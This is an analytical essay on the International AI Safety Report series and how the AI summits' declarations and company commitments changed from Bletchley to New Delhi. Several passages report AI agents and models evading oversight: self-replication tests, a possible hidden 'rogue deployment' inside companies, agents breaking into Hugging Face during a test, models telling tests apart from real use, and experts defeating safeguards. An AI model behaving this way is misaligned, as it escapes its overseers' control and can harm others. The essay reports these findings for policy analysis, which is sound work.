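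Keeping findings separate from policy recommendations has not always been easy. The interim edition's conclusion states that the precautionary principle "implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend money on understanding and addressing the risks. Under this principle, a lack of certainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm, and governments disagree about when it applies. The 2026 edition states that several layers of safeguards offer more robust protection than one. This is a finding about what works, but a regulator could easily turn it into a rule.

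As with the 2023 paper, neutrality makes the findings easier for opponents of regulation to accept, but a neutral report leaves out what many officials most need to know. For instance, they can learn that incident reports help to gather evidence, but not whether the writers think a law should require such reports.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wanted to help policymakers with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

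The writers give the two errors equal weight, but in practice a demand for strong evidence usually favours doing nothing. Stephen Casper, who has helped to write all three editions, made this objection in 2025 with David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If only new rules have to be justified by proof, the existing situation continues whenever the science is unsettled.

Several features of AI make the bias worse. Companies hold much of the relevant data and have reasons to keep it private, so those that disclose least can benefit from a high standard of proof. For some risks, conclusive evidence would also come too late. For example, an attack would be the clearest proof that a chatbot can help a novice make a biological weapon.

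The reply is that policy without evidence can misfire, and the 2026 edition suggests how. If a government had decided in 2023 which models to regulate solely by the computing power used in their initial training, its rule could have missed some of the most capable systems while burdening less capable ones, because developers have since made large gains by other means. Restrictions on AI for hacking could also slow the development of tools that find weaknesses before attackers do. Governments also tend to leave rules in place after the reasons for them no longer apply.

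Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of policy. A duty to report serious incidents needs much less evidence to justify it than a ban on a type of model, because the duty is cheap, is easy to repeal and produces some of the missing evidence. Another option is to decide in advance what to do if a test shows a particular capability. Vaishnaw mentions such "if-then" commitments in his foreword as one of the edition's practical approaches.

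Some companies have already acted on incomplete evidence. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They did so although nobody could say how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still hold an attacker back. A government could likewise treat a lack of proof of safety as sufficient reason to act where the burden of a precaution is small compared with the possible harm.

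### Did wider authorship blunt the conclusions?

Pouget and colleagues warned that including more participants makes the work slower and its purpose less clear, and that political interests can dilute findings when policymakers help to draft them. If politics had diluted this report's findings, the passages on loss of control should show it, because experts disagreed about that risk more than almost any other.

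| Text | Current systems | Future systems |
|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper, October 2023 | Not capable enough to pose a significant risk | "A hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" |
| Interim edition, May 2024 | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | Experts disagree about how plausible it is, when it might occur and how hard it would be to mitigate |
| Second edition, February 2026 | They "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | Systems "are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation" |

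The wording did not become vaguer as more countries joined. The interim edition is slightly clearer than the British paper because it separates what experts agree on from what they dispute. The 2026 edition states the point of agreement without mentioning a consensus and replaces the description of the dispute with an observation about progress. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is new evidence that officials can follow over time.

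The summary passage in the 2026 edition no longer tells readers that experts disagree about the likelihood. The contributors' description of themselves changed in the same way. In both 2024 and 2025 they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but in 2026 only that they "differ on some points".

The firmer wording is partly due to better evidence. The rest is probably due to the report's design, because the chair can overrule the panel and so does not have to weaken a sentence until 30 governments accept it. None of the texts gives a probability for loss of control in these passages, including the one that a single government wrote alone. The remaining vagueness is therefore more likely to come from the state of the science than from diplomacy.

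The same design limits the report's legitimacy. The report clearly gained some, because countries that had no part in the 2023 paper could now comment on drafts and see a dissent in print. Their comments may also have influenced the report. After Seoighe complained about the tone, Bengio and his fellow experts opened the next edition by stating that most of the time AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. But because no government approved the text, none has to defend it, and a delegation can reject findings that its own nominee advised on.

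The panel's membership also still reflects the UK's invitations to the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) describes its national members as nominees from the invited countries, which Pouget and colleagues noted were largely high-income. Under the rules, membership should be reviewed after each summit, but by 2026 the only addition was the OECD. Most of the governments at the much larger Paris summit had nominated nobody to the panel.

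## Did the later reports shape what was agreed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi?

The International AI Safety Report most clearly influenced the Seoul summit, where governments referred to it by name and described two severe risks in more detail than they had at Bletchley. They did not mention it in the Paris statement nine months later, and the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

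| Summit | Edition published beforehand | References to the report in the outcome texts | Risks from AI in the outcome texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Interim, 17 May 2024 | Leaders intend to use it; ministers "note" it | Help with chemical and biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | First full edition, 29 January 2025 | None | Mainly risks to the integrity of information |
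| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | Second full edition, 3 February 2026 | None | None, apart from "potential security aspects" |

These dates gave officials little more time than they had before Bletchley. But governments with nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel could learn each edition's contents from the drafts, so late publication is weaker evidence than it was in 2023 that a report did not influence what was agreed.

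### Seoul: two severe risks

Governments agreed three texts in Seoul, all included in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed a short declaration, with an annex on cooperation in AI safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement.

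The leaders mentioned the report only in the annex to their declaration, where they affirmed that they intended to use assessments such as the report to "guide and align" their policies, "where appropriate". No outcome text since has gone as far, although "where appropriate" leaves each government free to ignore the findings. The ministers were more reserved, writing that they "note the publication" of the interim edition and looked forward to the final one. Diplomats use "note" to acknowledge a document without agreeing with it, and the ministers did not attribute any particular finding to the report.

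They did, however, describe risks that the report covers. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it had the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying itself and adapting without permission.

This is a marked change from Bletchley, where negotiators removed the claim that AI might seek influence and settled for "unintended issues of control". The word "propensity" brings back much of that idea, because it implies that a system might tend to escape oversight as well as be able to. The ministers were also more careful about the evidence than the Bletchley negotiators, writing that such capabilities "could" pose severe risks and that governments needed more empirical data on highly capable AI agents.

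The interim edition may have helped bring this about, but there are at least two other explanations. First, much of the vocabulary already existed. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers covered tests for "self-replicating" models. The evaluation group ARC Evals was also already testing what it called autonomous replication and adaptation. Second, the group of countries had changed. China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but is on neither of the Seoul lists, so negotiators had one fewer major power to satisfy.

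The Seoul ministers' most surprising omission was cyberattacks. In 2023 the UK had treated them as a more immediate problem than biological weapons, and governments had named cybersecurity at Bletchley. If the ministers had worked through the interim edition and picked out its best-supported risks, they are unlikely to have left out cyberattacks.

The rest of the statement reflects the priorities of the hosts, South Korea and the UK, who organised it around safety, innovation and inclusivity. Under innovation, ministers encouraged companies to use low-power AI chips, a subject of obvious interest to South Korea, one of the world's largest chip producers.

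The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. Agreed thresholds would have given later evidence a practical use, because new findings could have shown that a model had crossed one.

### Where the companies' commitments came from

Sixteen AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, summarises the main promises. The companies promised that they would assess risks throughout a model's life, define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They would also publish their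 frameworks for this by the time of the Paris summit.

None of this could have come directly from the British discussion paper, which contained no proposed duties for companies, or from the interim edition, which had to be neutral on policy. A much closer match is *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a catalogue of company practices that the UK published in the same week as the discussion paper. The first of its nine practices, "responsible capability scaling", means that a company sets risk thresholds in advance, decides what safeguards each one requires, and is prepared to pause if those safeguards are not ready. This is essentially the central promise of the Seoul commitments.

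Six other practices from the catalogue also recur:

- testing models for dangerous behaviour
- sharing information about models and their risks
- protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- making it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- helping people to identify AI-generated content
- doing research on the risks of AI

The most obvious practice the companies left out is control over training data. They gave no reason, but they may have been reluctant because an audit of that data could have revealed copyrighted or personal material.

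Companies had already adopted or promised most of these practices before the UK published its catalogue. Anthropic had published a scaling policy with thresholds in September 2023, and leading American companies had promised the White House that July to do much of the rest. The White House promises also went into other international texts. According to Kraus, Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the G7 code was "built heavily upon" them. The catalogue can therefore be understood as a link between what a few companies already did and what sixteen companies then promised.

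The risk overviews may still have contributed indirectly. A company that promises to set thresholds has to decide which dangers they should cover, and the catalogue was mostly about procedure. The discussion paper and the interim edition both described dangers that a threshold could address, such as help with biological weapons. But companies' own safety researchers had been working on the same dangers for years.

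The commitments have had limited effect. Several signatories had still not published a framework by the New Delhi summit, and companies had been inconsistent about transparency and outside evaluation, as IAPS noted. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) described a wider retreat. The French developer Mistral objected that the assessment behind the article penalised companies that release their models openly, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

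### Paris: an edition that governments did not mention

The first full edition came out twelve days before the Paris summit. It was the most thorough overview of AI risks that governments had commissioned, but the Paris statement did not mention it.

The countries listed safe, secure and trustworthy AI among their priorities, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. But they did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. Most of the text is about access to AI, public-interest projects, jobs and energy. The countries looked to the United Nations' planned scientific panel for future evidence.

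France had its own reasons for this emphasis. In late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect new European companies such as Mistral. Kraus argues that Donald Trump cannot explain the whole shift, because France had begun planning its summit well before he won the 2024 election. Kraus also points to competition with China, pressure from industry and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. Collecting that kind of evidence was outside the report's remit.

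The summit was a success on France's terms. European leaders said they would invest about €200 billion in data centres and computing power, according to Neowin's *US and UK refuse to join global declaration on trustworthy AI*, which drew on the Guardian. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*.

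About sixty countries endorsed the statement, including France, India and China, along with the European Union and the African Union. The United States and the UK refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The UK said that the statement did not offer enough clarity on global governance or deal adequately with national security. US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that too much regulation could paralyse a promising technology.

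If the UK and US governments meant what they said, any change France made to satisfy one would have made the text worse for the other. A paragraph on the report's findings about cyberattacks and weapons might have met part of the British objection, but it would hardly have appealed to Vance. The UK may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, in which case better wording would have made no difference.

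The UK was the report's main sponsor, yet it declined to endorse the outcome of the summit for which the edition was published. Its refusal shows that backing an evidence paper has little to do with endorsing an agreement.

### New Delhi: India's own working groups

India had seven working groups, one for each of the summit's themes, or "chakras". They produced the documents and projects that governments mention in the declaration. The Embassy of India, Belgrade, has the final text on its website as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

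| Theme | Output | Governments' response in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "Take note" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for successful uses of AI | "Take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note | "Recognize the development" |
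| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "Take note" |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | "Take note" of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling workers; a playbook on workforce development | "Take note" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure | "Recognize" the principles; "take note" of the playbook |

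The New Delhi declaration mentions about ten supporting documents, so India clearly had no objection to including such references. The International AI Safety Report is not mentioned, although its findings were meant to inform discussions at the summit, according to a press release reproduced in Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio presented the report in New Delhi, so delegates had the chance to hear about it.

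Some of India's outputs are a different kind of evidence. The Global AI Impact Commons began with more than 80 "impact stories" from over 30 countries, according to an agency story in LatestLY, *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Landmark Global Declarations* (2026). The collection could help a health ministry copy a project that worked elsewhere, but it contains only successes, so it can't show how often similar projects fail.

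The report and the summit also overlapped less in scope than before. India's declaration is largely about the AI divide between countries and has a passage on energy-efficient AI, while the 2026 edition dropped its sections on that divide and on the environment. The edition's figures on how unevenly people use AI support India's case for wider access, but India chose that theme before the edition appeared and did not need the report to justify it.

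Thirteen developers also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to improve tests in different languages and cultural settings. IAPS called this a retreat from Seoul, because the commitments include no thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model. Better tests in more languages could still improve safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. Ministers in Seoul had recognised the need for tests that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity two years earlier, so this promise comes from the safety summits as well as from India's agenda.

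### What changed in the New Delhi text

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated to EU member states on 10 February, a week after the 2026 edition came out. The final text has the same substance, which shows how little was still open to negotiation. It corrects "in complimentarily with" to "in complementarity with" and "we will work to fostering" to "we will work to foster", adopts the British spelling of "centred", and adds a comma. The heading above the list of endorsers now mentions international organisations as well as countries.

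DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reported that negotiators had earlier renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" and omitted "inclusivity". It said that these changes, together with the EU's selective support for some provisions, reflected unresolved differences between governments. The draft of 10 February already uses the name "Trusted AI Commons" and contains neither "inclusivity" nor "inclusive". If DGA Group is right, the changes came before that date, in a version that nobody appears to have published.

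The names of India's working groups make the account more plausible. India originally called two of its themes "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", but the declaration calls them "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The same two ideas, safety and inclusion, disappeared from the headings, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

It is less clear who wanted the changes. No public document records an American request for either one, though the United States is an obvious candidate because its government associates both words with policies it opposes. Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'* reports that at the summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and said that a focus on safety and speculative risks kept developing countries from taking full part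 in the AI economy. India may instead have made the changes in advance to avoid a dispute.

India's ministers continued to talk about safety in public. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* quotes the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying that countries "must also find collective solutions for mitigating risks". On the day governments endorsed the declaration, he said that safety and trust were "at the centre", according to Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*. Trust is prominent in the declaration, but the closest equivalent to safety is the phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", and security usually means protection from attackers, which is only part of safety.

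The declaration comes closest to the report's concerns in the clause "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This resembles the 2023 discussion paper's call for more research, but it is so general that a drafter could have written it without reading any evidence paper.

### Who endorsed the New Delhi declaration

The number of endorsers rose after the summit. On 21 February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). By 24 February there were 91, because Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). By 2 March the Indian government counted 92. The embassy's list has 89 names, including Bangladesh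 but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it was probably made between the first two counts.

The endorsers include both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. According to Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026), Vaishnaw told reporters the day before the announcement that there was already a "huge consensus" and that India was "just trying to maximize the number". A host with that aim has good reason to remove any sentence that might deter a country from endorsing. Governments were also much less willing to support more specific documents. Only 22 countries backed the charter on access to AI, although all the endorsers had taken note of it.

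### The United States: no to the evidence, yes to the declaration

The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out on 3 February. The Department of Commerce, which had provided the American nominee for the previous edition, gave no public explanation. The government may have disliked the findings, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects more broadly, since it had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement weeks before.

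Eighteen days later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. This surprised some observers, because Kratsios had told delegates the day before that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and Common Dreams had reported that it would apparently not endorse the text. Brookings plausibly suggests that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

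The American position makes sense if backing evidence can be politically riskier than endorsing an agreement. A government that backs a report on the risks of AI gives its critics something to quote if it then does nothing about those risks. Endorsing a declaration that mentions no risks has no such drawback. If India had added one sentence welcoming the report's findings, endorsing the declaration might have exposed the United States to much more criticism, and it might have refused, as it had in Paris. India very much wanted a long list of endorsers, so it probably would not have thought the sentence worth the risk of losing one.

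China was in the reverse position in 2024, when it had a nominee on the panel for the interim edition but did not join the Seoul texts. These cases show that governments can agree on a text without accepting the same evidence, and that a government can help prepare the evidence and still not join the text. They do not prove that evidence is irrelevant.

American behaviour since then fits the same pattern. France, which holds the G7 presidency in 2026, proposed a group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States would not join the other six governments in a joint statement and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), relaying a Politico Europe report. France therefore published a summary in its own name. A White House official said the administration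 was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy.

### The case for influence

The best argument that the reports mattered starts with Seoul. Within seven months of Bletchley, governments went from a vague clause about control to a list of specific behaviours that researchers could test for. The text containing that list also mentions the report, and most of the governments had nominated someone to comment on the report.

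In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, leaders set out their ambition for an international network to advance AI safety science, and ten founding members launched one in November 2024. Their mission statement, quoted by the American standards agency NIST, says they want to promote "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". This is very close to the purpose of the report. However, both projects probably grew mostly out of a shared idea, because the UK and the United States had announced their own safety institutes by November 2023, before Bengio had written anything for the series.

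The change in priorities also affected the institutes. In 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. In November 2026, Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that the centre had lost its leader while the White House was drawing it closer.

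The strongest evidence that the reports had influence is that governments kept commissioning them. Governments asked for one report at Bletchley, resolved in Seoul to work together on more, and kept nominating advisers after the summits had turned to other subjects. The United Nations then created a panel co-chaired by Bengio. In its first report, the panel argued that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. This is essentially the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma". The series has clearly influenced how governments and international bodies collect evidence, but that is much less than influencing what they agree to do about it.

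### The case against

The evidence on several risks, including cyberattacks, grew between the interim edition and the 2026 edition, while governments went from describing severe risks to mentioning none. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the same change in language, from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.

The hosts' priorities predict the outcome texts much better than the reports do. The UK wanted a summit on safety, South Korea added innovation and inclusivity, France wanted investment and public-interest AI, and India wanted wider access for developing countries. Each largely got the text it wanted. If the reports had determined the agenda, it should have become more concerned with risk. Even the Seoul passages that suggest the reports had influence come from a summit that the UK co-hosted.

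The G7 is a useful comparison because it has no equivalent of the International AI Safety Report. Its leaders went from a detailed code of conduct on AI risks in 2023 to a 2025 statement on prosperity that, Kraus found, never uses the word "safety". The AI summits changed in much the same way over the same period, even though each had a new evidence paper. This suggests that politics outside the meetings drove both changes, and that the reports did little to slow the change at the AI summits.

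The report may have had effects that don't appear in the summit declarations. Governments might act on it at home, or cooperate in smaller groups where they don't need dozens of endorsements. National institutes have tested models together, Canada and the UK have signed an agreement between their institutes, and several American states have passed AI laws. Nothing in the public record connects these steps to a particular finding in the report, but officials seldom say what they have been reading, and a domestic regulator is freer than a summit host to use evidence that another government dislikes.

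## How quickly do these papers go out of date?

How long a discussion paper stays accurate depends on what it describes. A statement about what AI systems cannot yet do may be out of date within months, while an explanation of why they are hard to test stays accurate for much longer.

Five claims from the UK's 2023 discussion paper illustrate this. In the table, "held" means later evidence is consistent with the claim. "Overtaken" means the claim was reasonable in 2023 but no longer describes the best systems or the state of research. "Still open" means the evidence is inconclusive.

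| Claim in October 2023 | Verdict | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents struggle with most tasks and "often get stuck in loops" | Overtaken | Agents complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours |
| No AI system can replicate autonomously | Still open | Models pass many simplified tests, but probably could not do it in real conditions in 2025 |
| AI gives cyberattackers only limited help | Overtaken | Models carry out whole attacks on undefended test networks |
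| Studies of biological risk have not compared AI with web search | Overtaken | Several have, with mixed results |
| Rapid progress will continue for several years | Held | The length of tasks that AI can complete has kept growing quickly |

### Agents and continued progress

In 2023 the UK government wrote that agents "cannot self-correct, or fail at crucial steps". Its evidence included an ARC Evals test in which agents struggled to list BBC news articles. ARC Evals, now called METR, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

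METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page updated as the group tests new models, explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

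In October 2025 the UK government published the first Key Update, a short supplement to the International AI Safety Report. The update reported that the best 50 per cent horizon had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours over the previous year. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When METR added the result to its page in May, it warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

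Agents did much worse at ordinary office work, at least in 2025. The UK government cited one study in which the best agents completed 30 per cent of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, and another in which the best model completed 12 per cent of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. These results are older than Mythos Preview, so they may be out of date too. But METR cautions that its tasks are tidier than real work, and that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. The claim about loops is therefore plainly out of date for software, but less clearly so for jobs that depend on context and other people.

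The same figures support the department's forecast of continued progress, as do tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent by mid-2025. The department had mentioned cheap improvements after initial training, which produced many of the recent gains, but put more weight on larger training runs.

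### Cyberattacks

The department had expected AI to become more useful to attackers, and it did. AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", which would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

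A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Attackers may therefore soon have had access to more than one such model, depending on each model's safeguards.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no staff watching for intruders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* noted that some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, launched without causing a catastrophe. This is a fair point about harm,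 which also depends on attackers' motives and how quickly defenders respond, but a tool that can work through an attack from start to finish gives much more than limited help.

Much newer papers also went out of date on the same subject. The first Key Update described significant weaknesses in AI's ability to carry out full attack sequences alone. In December 2025, AISI reported that models struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Mythos Preview completed its first simulated attack six months after the Key Update and about four months after AISI's report.

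### Biology

Researchers had begun to compare AI with web search by March 2024, when Walsh (2024) reviewed two studies. In one, the research organisation RAND asked 15 groups of three people to plan a biological attack. All the groups could use the internet, and some also had a chatbot. RAND concluded that language models did not increase the risk of an attack. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement because the study tested only planning.

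The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, compared people who had GPT-4 with people who had only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The best evidence so far comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without the usual filters on dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Among participants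 with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

That is only nine people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but they could not rule out that it had no benefit. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

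AISI found a much larger effect on written protocols. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. Both findings can be true, since a person may have good instructions but lack the practical skill to follow them. The statement that nobody had made the comparison is therefore out of date, but the question behind it is still open.

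The results of careful experiments can also come out late. The trial ended in August 2025, but Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026. That was two weeks after the 2026 International AI Safety Report came out and in the middle of the New Delhi summit. By then, companies had released newer models than those in the trial.

### Replication and loss of control

AISI tests some of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded over 60 per cent of the time. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

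The tests are simplified, and AISI thought models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete many actions in a row without anyone noticing. It had also seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. But AISI was judging the models of 2025, and the later results on network attacks suggest that at least some of the necessary skills have improved a great deal since.

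After four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, it concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). This is a more serious warning than any the department could support with evidence in 2023. But "plausibly" and "minimal" are important qualifications, and running a hidden group of agents on a company's own machines is easier than surviving on the open internet.

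In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who fear loss of control can point to agents that exceeded their developer's intentions and had the skill to do damage. Sceptics can reply that the test rewarded hacking, and that one break-in does not show that a system would seek lasting influence or keep it once people tried to shut it down. The department's description of the risk as "hotly disputed" still holds, but "hypothetical" is now harder to defend for the early steps towards loss of control.

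### Annex B's forecasts

Despite their stated probabilities, only half of these six forecasts from Annex B can be settled.

| Forecast to 2025 | Probability | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sophisticated attackers will carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | 95–100% | Held | Police and companies report that AI has made hacking easier for criminals |
| Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as the general population | 80–90% | Still open | Criminal use is well documented, but its extent is not |
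| Physical security risks will rise as more physical systems use generative AI | 55–75% | Still open | Annex B gives no measure of the risk |
| Generative AI will speed up some related technologies, such as quantum computing | 40–50% | Still open | Researchers use AI to improve algorithms and plan experiments, but its effect on any one technology is hard to isolate |
| Generative AI will fully automate hacking | 25–35% | Held | Models still needed human guidance for full attacks in late 2025 |
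| Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones | 10–20% | Held | They were four to eight months behind |

The evidence for the first forecast includes a Europol report that the UK government cited in the first Key Update. Europol, the EU's police agency, described a rise in malicious language models that made it easier for offenders to commit crimes. The figure for open-source models comes from outside data that AISI used in December 2025.

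For the last two forecasts in the table, "held" means that the authors thought the event unlikely and it did not happen. This is some evidence of good judgement, but two events are far too few to show whether their probabilities were right. If hacking an undefended test network counts, the event in the hacking forecast happened only a few months after the forecast period ended.

The unresolved forecasts are mostly about quantities that nobody measures. For example, researchers would need a reliable survey of criminals to compare how fast criminals and other people adopt AI.

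The 2023 discussion paper's account of the conditions that make risks worse has lasted better than its description of the models. A minister who relied on the paper in 2026 would have badly underestimated what AI could do, but would have understood fairly well why it was hard to make safe. In 2023, users could often get past a model's safeguards with a simple trick. Two years later, AISI had still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although this had become harder for some. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and over 7 hours to defeat those of another model released six months later.

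### How much can change between two summits?

The growth in time horizons gives a rough idea of how fast a description of AI ages. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks at 80 per cent reliability had doubled about every four months since late 2024. At that rate it doubles three times in a year, so a year-old report describes systems with an eighth of today's horizon. In seven months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.4.

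In November 2025, AISI's own estimate for cyber tasks was slower, at eight months. By February 2026, AISI had revised it to 4.7 months, and the next two models were well ahead of even that faster trend. The table uses both four and eight months to show how much depends on the rate, and it rounds the gaps between summits to whole months.

| Gap between summits | Months | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every eight months |
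|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 7 | 3.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Seoul to Paris | 9 | 4.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Paris to New Delhi | 12 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 16 | 16 times | 4 times |

The faster rate probably overstates the change before the Paris summit, because AISI calculated it from models released since late 2024. The first Key Update provides a check on the later figures. It reports a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which is roughly sevenfold and close to the eightfold rise in the table.

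The gaps between summits have grown while AI has improved faster. If no newer edition of the International AI Safety Report appears before Geneva, the latest edition's evidence will be almost 19 months old when delegates meet there. In that time, the horizon would have grown about 25-fold at the faster rate and fivefold at the slower one.

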